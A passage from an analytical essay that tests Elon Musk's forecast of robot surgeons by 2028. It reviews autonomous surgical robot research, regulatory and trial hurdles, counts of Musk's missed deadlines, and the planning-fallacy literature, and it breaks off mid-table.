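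The FDA may have cleared more advanced robots since 2023, but surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals in September 2026, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026). The systems closest to the forecast are in laboratories.

### Clipping and cutting

The best-known of these systems is SRT-H, short for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to control a da Vinci surgical robot during one phase of a gallbladder removal. In this phase, the surgeon uses small clips to close the duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder, then cuts between the clips. A mistake here can damage the main bile duct and leave the patient ill for years.

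The team divided the phase into 17 steps and recorded people steering the robot through them on pig gallbladders outside the body. *ImitateCholec*, which makes the recordings available to other researchers, reports more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 organs, about 20 hours in all. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately started with an error, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover from it.

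SRT-H learned to imitate these recordings with two neural networks. Every three seconds, the first uses the latest images from the camera inside the work area to select an instruction in ordinary words. The instruction can be the next step or a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The second network turns the instruction and the images into about two seconds of movement. Because the instructions are in words, a surgeon can read what the robot is about to do and overrule it.

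The researchers then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had never seen, and it completed all 17 steps on every one. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools, which is normally a nurse's job. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot still worked when the researchers moved its starting position or stained the tissue with a blood-like dye.

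*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports a preliminary comparison in which SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly and over shorter distances than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. The team had altered the instruments to make the same movements without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same organs. The comparison therefore measured skill at moving the instruments, not patient outcomes.

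Eight successes out of eight is impressive for a robot but is weak evidence of safety. A robot that failed 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.7 to the power of 8). Surgeons seriously injure the bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, and eight organs are too few to show that a robot matches that rate. These organs also didn't bleed or move with an animal's breathing. Axel Krieger, who leads the Johns Hopkins team, called the result a proof of concept.

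### Operating on living animals

An earlier robot from Krieger's team, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), joined two ends of intestine inside a live pig in 2022. According to New Atlas, staff had marked the tissue in advance and given the robot a plan to follow. SRT-H needed no markers, but it operated only on dead tissue.

In 2026 a team in Seoul trained a robot on recordings of a surgeon's movements and had it operate on live rabbits (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). The team attached small sensors to the surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 attempts at removing the appendix from four live rabbits, 135 minutes in total. Most of these attempts were rehearsals without the final cut. A neural network trained on the recordings then controlled two robot arms on four other rabbits, including the electric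 current that cuts and seals the tissue.

The robot removed the appendix from three of the four rabbits. It took hold of the appendix, lifted it, brought up the second instrument and burned through the tissue in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit stopped an arm before the network could do anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four were alive a week later.

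The robot still relied on a surgeon to decide what to do next, which is a large part of a surgeon's job. The surgeon put the instruments in place, then pressed a key to start each of the four phases. The team had built software to identify the phase from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as a random guess among four phases. The camera in the live operations produced different images from those used to train the software. In simulated operations, letting similar software choose the phase cut the share of successful approaches from 81% to 25%.

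The team also found that practice on dead rabbits gave the robot almost no advantage on live ones once it had enough recordings from live animals, so a developer may need to collect a great deal of data in real operations. In the simulator, several versions of the network that were better at predicting the surgeon's recorded movements were more dangerous when they controlled the arms, so a developer can't assume that a surgical robot is getting safer just because it imitates surgeons more closely.

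Autonomous cancer surgery is at an earlier stage. The surgeon has to remove the whole tumour with a thin margin of healthy tissue, without being able to see where the tumour ends. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on kidney tumours, identifies only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a solid, tumour-like mass by itself. In one the tumour was a piece of rubber, in another a flat shape on a pig's tongue, and in the third the robot only had to reopen a blocked airway, so it could leave some of the tumour behind.

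### A humanoid at the operating table

These robots were all arms designed for surgery or laboratories. The closest thing to Optimus in an operating room is the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Liang, Thareja and colleagues used it to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs (*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, 2026). The results appeared in Nature on 8 July, according to ABC7 Los Angeles (*'Surgie' the humanoid robot makes history with world-first live animal surgeries*, 2026). A senior surgeon steered the robot from a console, so it was working at level 1.

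Keyhole surgery is particularly hard for a humanoid robot. Each instrument passes through a small hole in the abdominal wall and must pivot there, or it will tear the tissue. A da Vinci arm pivots at that point mechanically, but a humanoid has to locate the hole from camera images and continually adjust both hands as the patient breathes. A small error at the wrist also grows along the length of the instrument.

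In bench tests, the tip of the G1 humanoid's instrument strayed about 1.3 millimetres from a straight line but about 10 millimetres from a circle 80 millimetres across. Surgical robots in clinical use are accurate to about 1 millimetre. Thirteen surgeons also tried a standard training exercise, moving pegs across a board and back. They took an average of 118 seconds with the da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held instruments. Beating hand-held instruments is an achievement for a robot not designed for surgery. However, the hand-held instruments were jointed, which makes them awkward to use, and the surgeons had only about five minutes to practise.

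Steering the robot took 56 minutes for the first pig and 32 for the second. The team had to set up or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second, and the robot sometimes overheated. In the second pig, bile leaked and the liver bled a little, but the surgeon dealt with both. No clip applier fitted the humanoid, so people placed the clips by hand, a step that SRT-H had performed alone. Four of the people involved rated the system's readiness for patients at 2.5 out of 5 on average.

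Some of these problems are specific to the G1, which has an arm span of only about 45 centimetres. Optimus is close to adult size and should reach further. Sterility will be harder to solve. Hospitals sterilise surgical instruments with hot steam, which would ruin the motors and sensors in a humanoid's hand. The researchers covered the robot's arms with gloves, but they accept that this would not be enough for a human patient.

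### Why LASIK is an easy case

Musk's comparison with LASIK, the laser eye operation, has some merit. After the surgeon enters the settings and fixes the eye in position, the lasers cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue underneath in a programmed sequence. *Surgery 4.0* puts this at level 4.

The surgeon can program the laser because the result depends on a few measurements. A common approximation for the depth of tissue to remove, in micrometres, is the correction in dioptres times the square of the treated area's diameter in millimetres, divided by three. For 4 dioptres of short sight and an area 6 millimetres wide, this gives 4 × 36 ÷ 3, or 48 micrometres. Each laser pulse removes a tiny, predictable amount. The cornea is transparent, lies on the surface of the eye and has no blood vessels. A tracker moves the beam whenever the eye moves.

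Gallbladder surgery has none of these advantages. The surgeon doesn't know exactly where the duct and artery run until the surrounding fat is cut away, and their arrangement varies from patient to patient. Pulling on the tissue changes its shape, so a plan based on the previous day's scan is already wrong. If an artery bleeds, the blood hides the area where the surgeon has to work. A robot would have to make a new plan every few seconds, as SRT-H tries to do, whereas a LASIK machine carries out a single plan made beforehand.

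Bone milling resembles LASIK, since bone keeps its shape and shows up well on a scan. The AquaBeam, by contrast, removes soft tissue. The surgeon marks the area on an ultrasound image, and the water jet clears it automatically. So engineers can extend the LASIK method to some soft organs, one type of operation at a time, where imaging shows the target clearly and a small error does little harm. Robots could take over a good deal of surgical work this way without any of them being a better surgeon than a human.

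### What do doctors object to?

Arthur Caplan, the bioethicist who called the forecast "not credible", gave The Independent several reasons. Robots would have to beat people at heart, brain, bone, plastic and children's surgery, and progress has been slow even in prostate operations, where surgeons have long used robots. He thinks patients vary too much "to permit accurate programming" and that some work, such as repairing burns and injuries, "borders on art". Even a very good robot would have to be compared with human surgeons for years.

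His point about programming is the weakest, because engineers no longer have to write a rule for every patient. SRT-H learned from examples and handled eight organs that all looked somewhat different. But variation is still a problem, because a robot that learns this way needs examples of rare cases too. A surgeon can reason from anatomy when an artery is unusual, but the training data from 34 pigs may not include a similar one. The problem is most extreme in repairing injuries, such as those from car crashes, because every wound is different.

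The surgical trainee in Future Medicine was impressed by SRT-H but thought the move from dead organs to living patients would be extremely hard, because the robot would have to reach the right place in the body, control bleeding and respond to surprises. The rabbit experiment, published seven months later, answers part of this objection by showing that a learned system can cut living tissue safely at least a few times. However, the surgeon gave it access to the tissue and was ready to take over.

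The trainee also expects any autonomous surgery to come from purpose-built machines, not humanoids like Optimus. Liang and colleagues make the usual case that humanoids could work in existing rooms with ordinary instruments, and add that they might cost hospitals less. The trainee has the better argument for a forecast that falls due in 2028, because the surgeons needed almost five times as long with the humanoid as with the da Vinci. A hospital that wants an autonomous robot soon would do better to start with the da Vinci, which already works.

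### How could it happen quickly?

The pace of the research is the strongest reason for optimism. STAR followed marks on a pig's intestine in 2022, SRT-H completed 17 steps without marks in 2025, and a learned system cut living tissue in 2026. If that pace continues, a robot might well remove a live pig's gallbladder from start to finish by the end of 2028.

More data could speed this up. SRT-H learned its task from about 20 hours of recordings. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci operations in 2025, Yee and colleagues report, and the robot can record every movement of the instruments. If each operation took an hour at the console and only one in a thousand were usable, that would yield more than 3,000 hours of recordings a year. Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci, and the hospitals that use it have much better access to that data than Tesla does. But surgeons still do most keyhole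 surgery by hand, and sensors like those from Seoul could record that too.

Robots could also share their experience, as Diamandis said, while a young surgeon needs years to see a few hundred cases of one kind. But a software update can spread mistakes as quickly as skills, so hospitals would want each update tested before robots used it on patients.

Some of that testing can happen in simulation. Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, showed in November how digital copies of operating rooms can expose a robot to unfamiliar situations, according to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026). Yee and colleagues cite a robot that learned in simulation to hold back tissue, pick up gauze and place clips, and then did so in a live animal. They also warn that what a robot learns on simulated soft tissue doesn't transfer reliably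 to real tissue.

Musk argued that great surgeons are scarce. In 2015 the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated that five billion people could not get safe, affordable surgery when they needed it. A robot could help patients who would otherwise get no operation, even if it were worse than an average surgeon. This is a strong reason to develop surgical robots and to accept some risk in using them. But the need for surgery doesn't make the engineering easier, and a robot that was only better than no surgeon would not fulfil the forecast.

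Surgeons may not put up much resistance. Future Medicine cites an international survey in which 97% were willing to use AI in their work, although 53% had serious ethical concerns.

### What would proof and approval take?

Suppose a robot halved the rate of serious bile duct injuries, from 3 to 1.5 in 1,000. A trial would need about 31,000 patients, half of them treated by surgeons, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. A trial measuring a more common outcome would need far fewer. If 10% of surgeons' patients had some complication and 7% of the robot's did, about 2,700 patients would be enough. Either trial would cover only one type of operation, while Musk's forecast is about surgery in general.

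Smaller studies would have to come first, beginning with a few patients and a surgeon ready to take over. In January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* noted the lack of clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in patients. Tesla would have to fit the early studies and the large trial into the year or two between its first useful Optimus and Musk's deadline.

Existing surgical robots had an easier route to the market than autonomous ones may have. The FDA treats them all as moderate-risk devices, and 44 of the 49 that Lee and colleagues found came through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This often doesn't require testing on patients, and only 19 of the 49 had clinical data. An autonomous surgeon has no equivalent on sale. Lee and colleagues report speculation that the FDA would class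 such robots as high-risk and demand its strictest review, which takes much more time and money. Some people also think that a robot making its own decisions would be practising medicine, which the FDA doesn't regulate.

Musk's forecast was about ability, and a robot may be better than every surgeon before any agency lets it operate, since regulators have been slow before. But without trials in people, nobody would have good grounds for believing that it is better, because tests on pigs could show that the robot is skilful but not that its patients recover better.

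Liability is also unsettled. With today's robots, the surgeon makes the final decision and carries most of the responsibility. If nobody is supervising the robot, an injured patient might sue the hospital, the manufacturer or the software supplier, and courts would have to decide what a competent robot should have done. If a manufacturer had a million robots running the same software, one fault could lead to thousands of claims.

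Utah is already testing how to relax supervision of a medical AI. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions after they are made. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

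Regulators could use similar stages for surgery, starting with one simple operation on otherwise healthy patients, but they would have to move more slowly. If 100 patients in a row come to no serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%. That is probably acceptable for acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but it would be too high for gallbladder surgery because it is twice the rate at which surgeons injure the bile duct. A doctor who reviews an operation the next day also can't undo a bad cut, so a surgeon would have to stay in the room for many more cases before the robot worked alone.

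An easier first step is to have the robot assist a surgeon. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes simulated operations in which either an autonomous robot or human assistants of differing experience helped a surgeon. This arrangement keeps the surgeon in charge and able to stop the robot immediately, and it would let hospitals learn how often the robot makes mistakes.

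### A million robot surgeons

The world has roughly 1.1 million specialist surgeons, or about 1.6 million counting obstetricians, who also operate. Musk expects Optimus surgeons to outnumber human surgeons by the end of 2028. After more than 25 years of sales, hospitals have a little over 10,000 da Vinci robots, and each needs a surgeon to control it.

Each da Vinci robot is used for roughly 300 operations a year. A million robots working at that rate could do about 300 million, close to the Lancet Commission's estimate of 313 million operations a year worldwide. They would also need operating rooms, nurses, blood supplies and anaesthetists, and the world has only about half as many specialist anaesthetists as surgeons. Many places that are short of surgeons are short of all of these, so most of the robots would go unused unless machines took over the other jobs as well.

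## How does Musk do when all his goals are counted?

Critics cite the robotaxis, the Mars landings and the Roadster because Musk missed those dates badly, so these cases can't show how often he misses. Measuring that requires collecting his goals without first looking at how they turned out. The New York Times published the largest attempt, *NYT Analysis* by Grind, Ewing and colleagues, in June 2026, shortly before SpaceX was due to list its shares. *NYT Analysis* found that he had set hundreds of goals for his companies and delivered only a fraction of them by the dates he gave.

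### How the Times counted

*马斯克，十五年画了600多张“饼”，实现不到三分之一* (陈, 2026) describes how reporters went through more than 69,000 of Musk's social media posts, from 2011 to January 2026, and 19 Tesla investor calls held since 2021. They looked for statements about Tesla, SpaceX, X, xAI, the brain-implant company Neuralink and the tunnelling firm the Boring Company, and counted only those in which Musk committed himself to a future date. They left out podcasts and press interviews. They found 602 goals and tried to establish what had happened to each.

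NDTV gives the results as percentages, which correspond to roughly these numbers of goals:

| Outcome | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Met on time | 19% | 114 |
| Met late or never met | 35% | 211 |
| Impossible to verify | 33% | 199 |
| Not yet due | 13% | 78 |

The other 81% include some goals whose dates are still in the future, as Ara (2026) pointed out, so they are not all failures. Musk met the deadline for about 22% of the 524 goals that had fallen due, and for 35% of the 325 whose outcome the reporters could establish.

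The overall result depends most on the goals that couldn't be checked, either because nobody had published an update or because they were too vague to measure. Companies usually announce their successes, so the goals without updates were probably missed more often than met. But even if that is wrong, Musk would have to have met about three-quarters of the uncheckable goals on time (148 of 199) to have met half of all the goals that were due. So it is fairly safe to say that he misses most of his dates.

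It is much less clear how far Musk misses his goals. The Times grouped late goals with abandoned ones, although a car that arrives three months late is a very different failure from a Mars mission that never launches.

Musk set about 150 of the goals for SpaceX, and the Times judged these by a looser standard, counting a goal as met if it was reached within a year of its target date. The Daily Beast reports that SpaceX met 32% of them by this standard, and that 19% came more than a year late or not at all. The rest were too vague or too far in the future to check. Among the SpaceX goals with a known outcome, about five in eight were no more than a year late. That is much higher than 35%, but some of the difference comes from the extra year, so we can't tell from these figures whether SpaceX meets its deadlines more often than Tesla does. The looser standard may also explain why 陈 writes that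 Musk met about 30% of all 602 goals by their deadlines, while other reports give 19%.

### What the count can't show

The Times counted statements, so a goal Musk repeated could count many times. More than 60 of the 602 statements concern self-driving and robotaxis, and 19 concern Mars. Suppose a project takes five years, and every January Musk says it will be finished by December. He will be wrong four times and right once, a 20% success rate, even though he completed the project. If he had announced it once and finished on time, it would have counted as a single success.

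The count therefore gives extra weight to his longest delays. This is a fair way to judge how far to trust the next thing Musk says, but an unfair measure of how often his projects succeed. The percentages also weight every goal equally, so a promised app feature presumably counts as much as a landing on Mars.

Musk made the surgeon forecast and the retirement claim on a podcast, and the Times did not count podcast statements. His posts and investor calls can bring him legal trouble. In 2018 he wrote that he had secured the money to take Tesla private when he had not, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued him for misleading investors. He and Tesla paid $40 million to settle. He may well speak more loosely when chatting about the distant future, in which case the Times's figures would make the January forecasts look more reliable than they are.

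### Is he getting worse?

Musk met nearly three-quarters of the 13 goals he set in 2015. He met fewer than half of the 27 he set in 2020 on time, according to *馬斯克602項目標承諾 紐時分析僅19％準時達成* (魏, 2026). Several outlets, including The Irish Times in *The Cybertruck flopped, but investors are still buying Musk’s moonshots* (2026), concluded that his record was getting worse. Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and former friend of Musk's, told the Times that Musk had become "not too careful about how close his remarks are to the truth".

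Those two years contain only 40 of the 602 goals, though. If Musk met 9 of 13 in 2015 and 12 of 27 in 2020, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The full chart is better evidence. According to FlowingData (2026), it shows Musk declaring more goals over the years, achieving a roughly constant number in each of the past five, and leaving a rising number not achieved. Some of his recent goals are harder than his old ones, and some are not due yet, which lowers the share he has met so far. None of this makes a new date from him more credible, because he has been missing more of his dates in recent years.

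Two smaller counts also find that Musk is usually late. *SpaceX Milestone Tracker (2026)* (2026), from the market research seller New Market Pitch, lists 16% of SpaceX's dated milestones as on time, 31% as late and 53% as undelivered as of April 2026. Unlike the Times, it separates late from undelivered, though the undelivered group may include milestones that are not due yet. It also found that dates from Musk were missed more often than dates from the company.

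*Tracking Elon Musk Predictions*, from the satirical website MuskOmeter, lists 94 forecasts, of which 8 came true on time, 14 came true late, 5 came partly true, 46 failed and 21 are pending. It calculates his accuracy as 24% by counting each late or partly true forecast as half a success. Of the 73 forecasts that were due, 11% came true on time. Visitors can suggest forecasts, so famous failures are probably more likely to be listed than forgotten successes.

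### What he delivered late

"Sometimes I'm not on time," Musk said in April 2019, "But I get it done", according to SouthGATV's *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?* He said this at the same event where he promised a million robotaxis, but a good deal in his companies' history supports him.

In the table, the slip factor is the time a goal took divided by the time first promised for it, so a factor of 2 means the goal took twice as long as promised. The rocket dates come from New Space Economy (2026), which compared SpaceX's first announced date for each milestone with the date it was reached.

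| Goal | First promised for | Reached | Delay | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First launch of Falcon 1 | Mid-2004 | March 2006 | 21 months | 4.5 |
| First launch of Falcon 9 | First half of 2007 | June 2010 | 38 months | 3.2 |
| First launch of Falcon Heavy | 2013 | February 2018 | 55 months | 3.1 |
| First flight of Crew Dragon with astronauts | 2017 | May 2020 | 35 months | 2.0 |
| Second flight of a used booster | 2016 | March 2017 | 9 months | 2.4 |
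| Launch tower catches a Starship booster | 2022 | October 2024 | 33 months | 3.8 |
| Starlink opens to the public | About the start of 2020 | October 2020 | 9 months | 1.2 |
| Tesla makes 5,000 Model 3 cars in a week | End of 2017 | End of June 2018 | 6 months | 1.6 |

Musk later said that designing Falcon Heavy was far harder than strapping two Falcon 9 boosters to a third, which is how the job had first looked. The rocket has to light 27 engines almost at once, and the outer boosters push on the middle one so hard that SpaceX had to redesign it. When Musk set his first target date, he assumed parts that worked separately would work together, an assumption that also matters for a robot surgeon.

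Musk can miss his own deadline and still be early by the standards of his industry. NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing in September 2014 to fly astronauts to the International Space Station, and both aimed for 2017. SpaceX's Crew Dragon was almost three years late, but it still carried a crew four years before Boeing's capsule, which first did so in June 2024.

New Space Economy supports this by comparing dates according to who set them. Among the rocket milestones that SpaceX reached, the median slip factor was 2.74 for dates from Musk and 2.80 for dates from the company or NASA, with only four milestones in each group. But every abandoned or long-overdue target on its list was a Mars date that Musk had personally given. So his dates may be no more optimistic than his engineers' for real projects with customers, but much less reliable for projects that are still only aspirations.

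Experienced people had doubted some of the goals that Musk reached late. In 2013 an executive at Arianespace, the European launch company, dismissed reusable rockets as a dream that SpaceX was selling. SpaceX landed a booster from an orbital flight in December 2015, flew a used one 15 months later and now does both routinely. Musk's 2011 plan was to recover the rocket's upper stage too, which SpaceX never did, but reusing the booster alone was enough to make it the world's busiest launch company.

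Starlink had discouraging precedents. Iridium, which sold satellite phones, went bankrupt in 1999, and Teledesic gave up on satellite internet in 2002. When Musk announced his own network in January 2015, he said the first version would take about five years. SpaceX opened a public test after five years and nine months. Musk had allowed himself plenty of time, and the date slipped proportionally less than any other in the table. By the end of March 2026, Starlink had 10.3 million subscribers and about 9,600 satellites.

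Whether Musk met a goal can depend on which of his deadlines is used, as with Tesla's car production. Tesla originally planned to build 500,000 cars a year by 2020. In 2016, after heavy orders for the Model 3, it moved the deadline up to 2018. It fell far short that year but made about 510,000 cars in 2020, meeting the original deadline and missing the revised one by two years.

He has also done well against goals that Tesla's board tied to his pay. By April 2016 he had met 12 of the 20 milestones in a ten-year plan from 2012, according to Fortune (2016). A second plan, from 2018, required Tesla's market value to rise from under $60 billion to $650 billion within ten years, and it did so in about three. *Elon Musk delivered on Tesla's 'mission impossible' goals before* (Tully, 2025) acknowledges that success but calls the targets in the newest plan "even more delusional".

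The pay goals gave Musk ten years, while his public forecasts usually give him one to three. The goals also included Tesla's market value, which reflects what investors expect as well as what the company has built, so a promise that excites investors can help him reach a goal before it is kept.

A table of late successes has the opposite bias from a list of famous failures, because it leaves out the goals Musk never reached. It also gives little information about the products that did arrive. A count of deadlines would record the Cybertruck, Tesla's steel pickup, as a goal reached late. Musk unveiled it in 2019, with sales due to start in late 2021 at $39,900. Tesla delivered the first ones two years late and at much higher prices, and The Irish Times reports that the company will wind down production around the middle of 2027.

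### The interview's own forecasts

In the nearly three-hour Moonshots interview, Musk made several forecasts that were due within about a year, in addition to the remarks about surgeons and retirement that critics picked out. These forecasts provide another sample of his goals, and they weren't chosen for having failed, because nobody knew in January 2026 how they would turn out.

Many of his other remarks had no date. According to Singju Post, he bet that Tesla would have a factory for advanced chips so well sealed that he could eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar inside it, and he said that AI would take over chip design "soon enough". The table covers the forecasts that can be compared with events in 2026, including a few with ambiguous wording.

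| What Musk forecast | Position in early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches human level in 2026 | AI beats experts at many kinds of desk work, but no robot can do general physical tasks | Undefined |
| xAI releases Grok 5 in the first quarter | Still unreleased on 1 June | Missed |
| Grok 5 gets a near-perfect score on a hard exam for AI models | He gave no date apart from the model's release | Undefined |
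| Colossus 2 reaches a gigawatt by mid-January | Musk announced it on 17 January, but the site seemed to have far too little cooling | Probably late |
| Cortex 2, at half a gigawatt, is operational by mid-2026 | "Operational" could mean the first machines or the full half gigawatt | Undefined |
| SpaceX refuels a Starship in orbit late in 2026 | Not done by mid-November | Open, with under four weeks left |
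| Tesla gets a huge new Optimus factory in Austin | Under construction | Open |
| A flight to Mars in 2026 is unlikely | No Starship left for Mars | Met |
| China generates three times as much electricity as the United States in 2026 | About 2.4 times in 2025 | Out of reach |
| Mathematics becomes "extremely trivial" for AI | AI proved several famous conjectures in the autumn | Undefined, but largely borne out |

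Musk first promised Grok 5, an AI model in xAI's Grok family, for the end of 2025. The date he gave on the podcast was therefore already a postponement, and New Space Economy still listed the model as unreleased on 1 June 2026.

Musk said in January that Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, had become the first gigawatt cluster for training AI. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The research group Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that the data centre's cooling equipment could handle only about a third of a gigawatt. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a data centre can't run for long on more power than its cooling can handle. Cortex 2 is a similar but smaller cluster at Tesla's factory in Austin.

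The forecast about China is the easiest to check and the only one that didn't involve his companies or AI. Stellar Moments' *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity* (2026) summarises it as saying that China was on course to reach three times American output during the year. China started at 2.4 times, so if American output stayed flat, China's would have had to grow by 25% in one year. It usually grows by 5 to 7%. Musk was right that China is far ahead and still growing fast, but he overestimated its growth rate by a factor of about four.

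Musk's prediction of human-level AI is the hardest to judge because people disagree about what artificial general intelligence requires. Moonshots with Peter Diamandis summarises the interview as predicting it by 2026. Someone who defines it as the ability to do most work on a computer could argue that Musk was nearly right, but someone who also includes cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen would say that he was clearly wrong.

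His remark about mathematics has held up best. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Two other central conjectures in mathematical analysis follow from that result. In early November, The Quantum Insider reported that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-unsolved problem about the limits of quantum computers.

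"Extremely trivial" is still an exaggeration. The system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture ran for more than two days on a model that Anthropic has not released, and human experts then had to work through the proof to understand it. But anyone who dismissed the remark in January because Musk is always late would have badly misjudged the year that followed.

Four of the ten forecasts have a reasonably clear result, and Musk was right about one of them, the Mars flight that he didn't expect to happen. That 25% is close to the share of due goals that he met on time in the Times's count, but four forecasts are too few for the similarity to mean much. One success in four is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. The four are also not all independent, because xAI needed Colossus 2 to train Grok 5, so a delay to the data centre could delay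 the model. If Epoch AI was wrong about the cooling, Musk was right about two of the four.

### Does he do better with software than with machines?

Musk's forecasts about software seem, at first sight, more accurate than those about hardware. New Space Economy found that new rockets and spacecraft were typically about 35 months late, whereas xAI released its Grok 3 model in February 2025, less than two months after its deadline.

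Most of that gap disappears when the delays are compared with the time he promised. The median slip factor for new flight hardware was 3.1. For Grok 3 it was 2.2, though one model isn't enough to establish a pattern. In mid-2025 Musk announced Grok 5 for the end of that year, and it still hadn't been released 11 months after the announcement, so its slip factor will be at least 1.8. Musk is less late with AI models largely because he promises them only a few months ahead, which leaves less time for things to go wrong.

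New Space Economy also reports one project that was early. xAI built the first Colossus data centre, with 100,000 AI chips, in 122 days, and such a project normally takes about two years. That gives a slip factor of 0.17, but it isn't comparable with the others because it is measured against the industry's usual time, not a date Musk had promised. Reusable boosters would look early by that measure too. xAI was still fast, because it could buy the chips and racks ready-made and it worked on power, cooling and networking at the same time. A rocket company has to design most of its own parts, destroy some of them in tests and wait for a launch licence.

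Musk's record on self-driving is the strongest evidence against the idea that he is better at forecasting software. He has been missing his self-driving deadlines for most of a decade, mainly because the software was not safe enough to drive without supervision.

How much harm the software can do when it is wrong seems to matter more. xAI can release a chatbot that makes mistakes and correct it the following week. A mathematical proof is safer still, because a computer can check every step before anyone relies on it, and the system can fail a thousand times before it finds a proof that works. A self-driving car has to drive nearly every mile safely the first time, on roads its engineers have never seen.

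Musk made a similar distinction in the interview, saying that AI would take over office work before manual work because digital tasks are easier to automate than physical ones, according to the summary from Moonshots with Peter Diamandis. The events of 2026 fit that view well. An AI that proves theorems and a robot that removes gallbladders both depend on software, but the robot can't discard its failed attempts, so the history of self-driving is a better guide to the robot's progress than the history of Grok.

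## How much should missed deadlines lower confidence in a new one?

Even if self-driving is the best guide to Optimus, forecasters still have to turn its history into a date or a probability. Psychologists and planners have studied how to do this since the 1970s, mostly by looking at people who were late on projects much less ambitious than building robot surgeons.

### Why plans run late

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar ones ran late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested this in 1994 on 37 students who were finishing a thesis. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5. They had also predicted that they would need an average of 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

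Musk also included a margin, allowing four years instead of three, or a third more time. The students allowed 43% more time in their worst-case estimates but needed 64% more. A margin that forecasters choose for themselves can therefore be too small for the same reasons as the original estimate.

People in such experiments often remember their past delays but treat each one as a special case with its own cause. Musk called himself "the boy who cried FSD" in 2023, but in March 2025 he told Tesla's staff that his predictions had "a pretty good track record", according to The Independent's *Two words keep cropping up with Elon Musk’s business promises*. His critics can make the opposite mistake, because people tend to overestimate how long somebody else will take.

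*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells how Kahneman himself fell for the planning fallacy. He was working on a new school curriculum with a team whose members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. He asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done, and the expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this all along, but his own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team took eight years to finish.

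The team's first estimate came from what Kahneman called the inside view, in which people think through the steps of their own project. The expert's answer came from the outside view, which starts from what happened to similar projects. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) reports that simply asking people questions that prompt them to take the outside view makes their forecasts significantly more accurate.

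Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, called the reference class, works out how their results were distributed, and decides where the new project belongs in that distribution. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) cites Kahneman and Tversky's earlier advice that forecasters use "all the distributional information that is available". The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, according to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013).

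According to Flyvbjerg's work for Britain's transport ministry, planners of a rail project should add 40% to their first cost estimate if they would accept an even chance of going over budget, and 57% if they want the chance to be only one in five. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that the method moves the best guess towards the average of the class and widens the range around it. Critics of Musk usually make only the first correction, by naming a later date, but the range matters just as much to someone choosing a career.

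Choosing a reference class is harder for Optimus than for a railway, because nobody has finished a humanoid surgeon. John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, suggested self-driving cars as a comparison when he and Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Musk for the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He pointed out that driverless cars had given compelling demonstrations ten years earlier and were only now in wide service, while there was not yet a compelling demonstration of an advanced robot hand. Musk replied that Tesla had been working on humanoids for five or six years and could reuse the car's chips and the same basic AI. That is a fair reason to expect Optimus to take less time than the car did. But he also said that the hand, which has no counterpart in the car, was harder than all the robot's other electromechanical parts combined.

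### Turning old delays into a new date

A simple way to apply the outside view is to multiply Musk's three years by the slip factor of an earlier goal. The result is how long Optimus would take to overtake the best surgeons if it ran late in the same proportion. The table counts from December 2025, when he made the forecast, and measures unfinished goals up to 5 December 2026.

| Goal | Years promised | Years taken | Slip factor | Three years would end in |
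|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink opens to the public | 5 | 5.8 | 1.2 | Mid-2029 |
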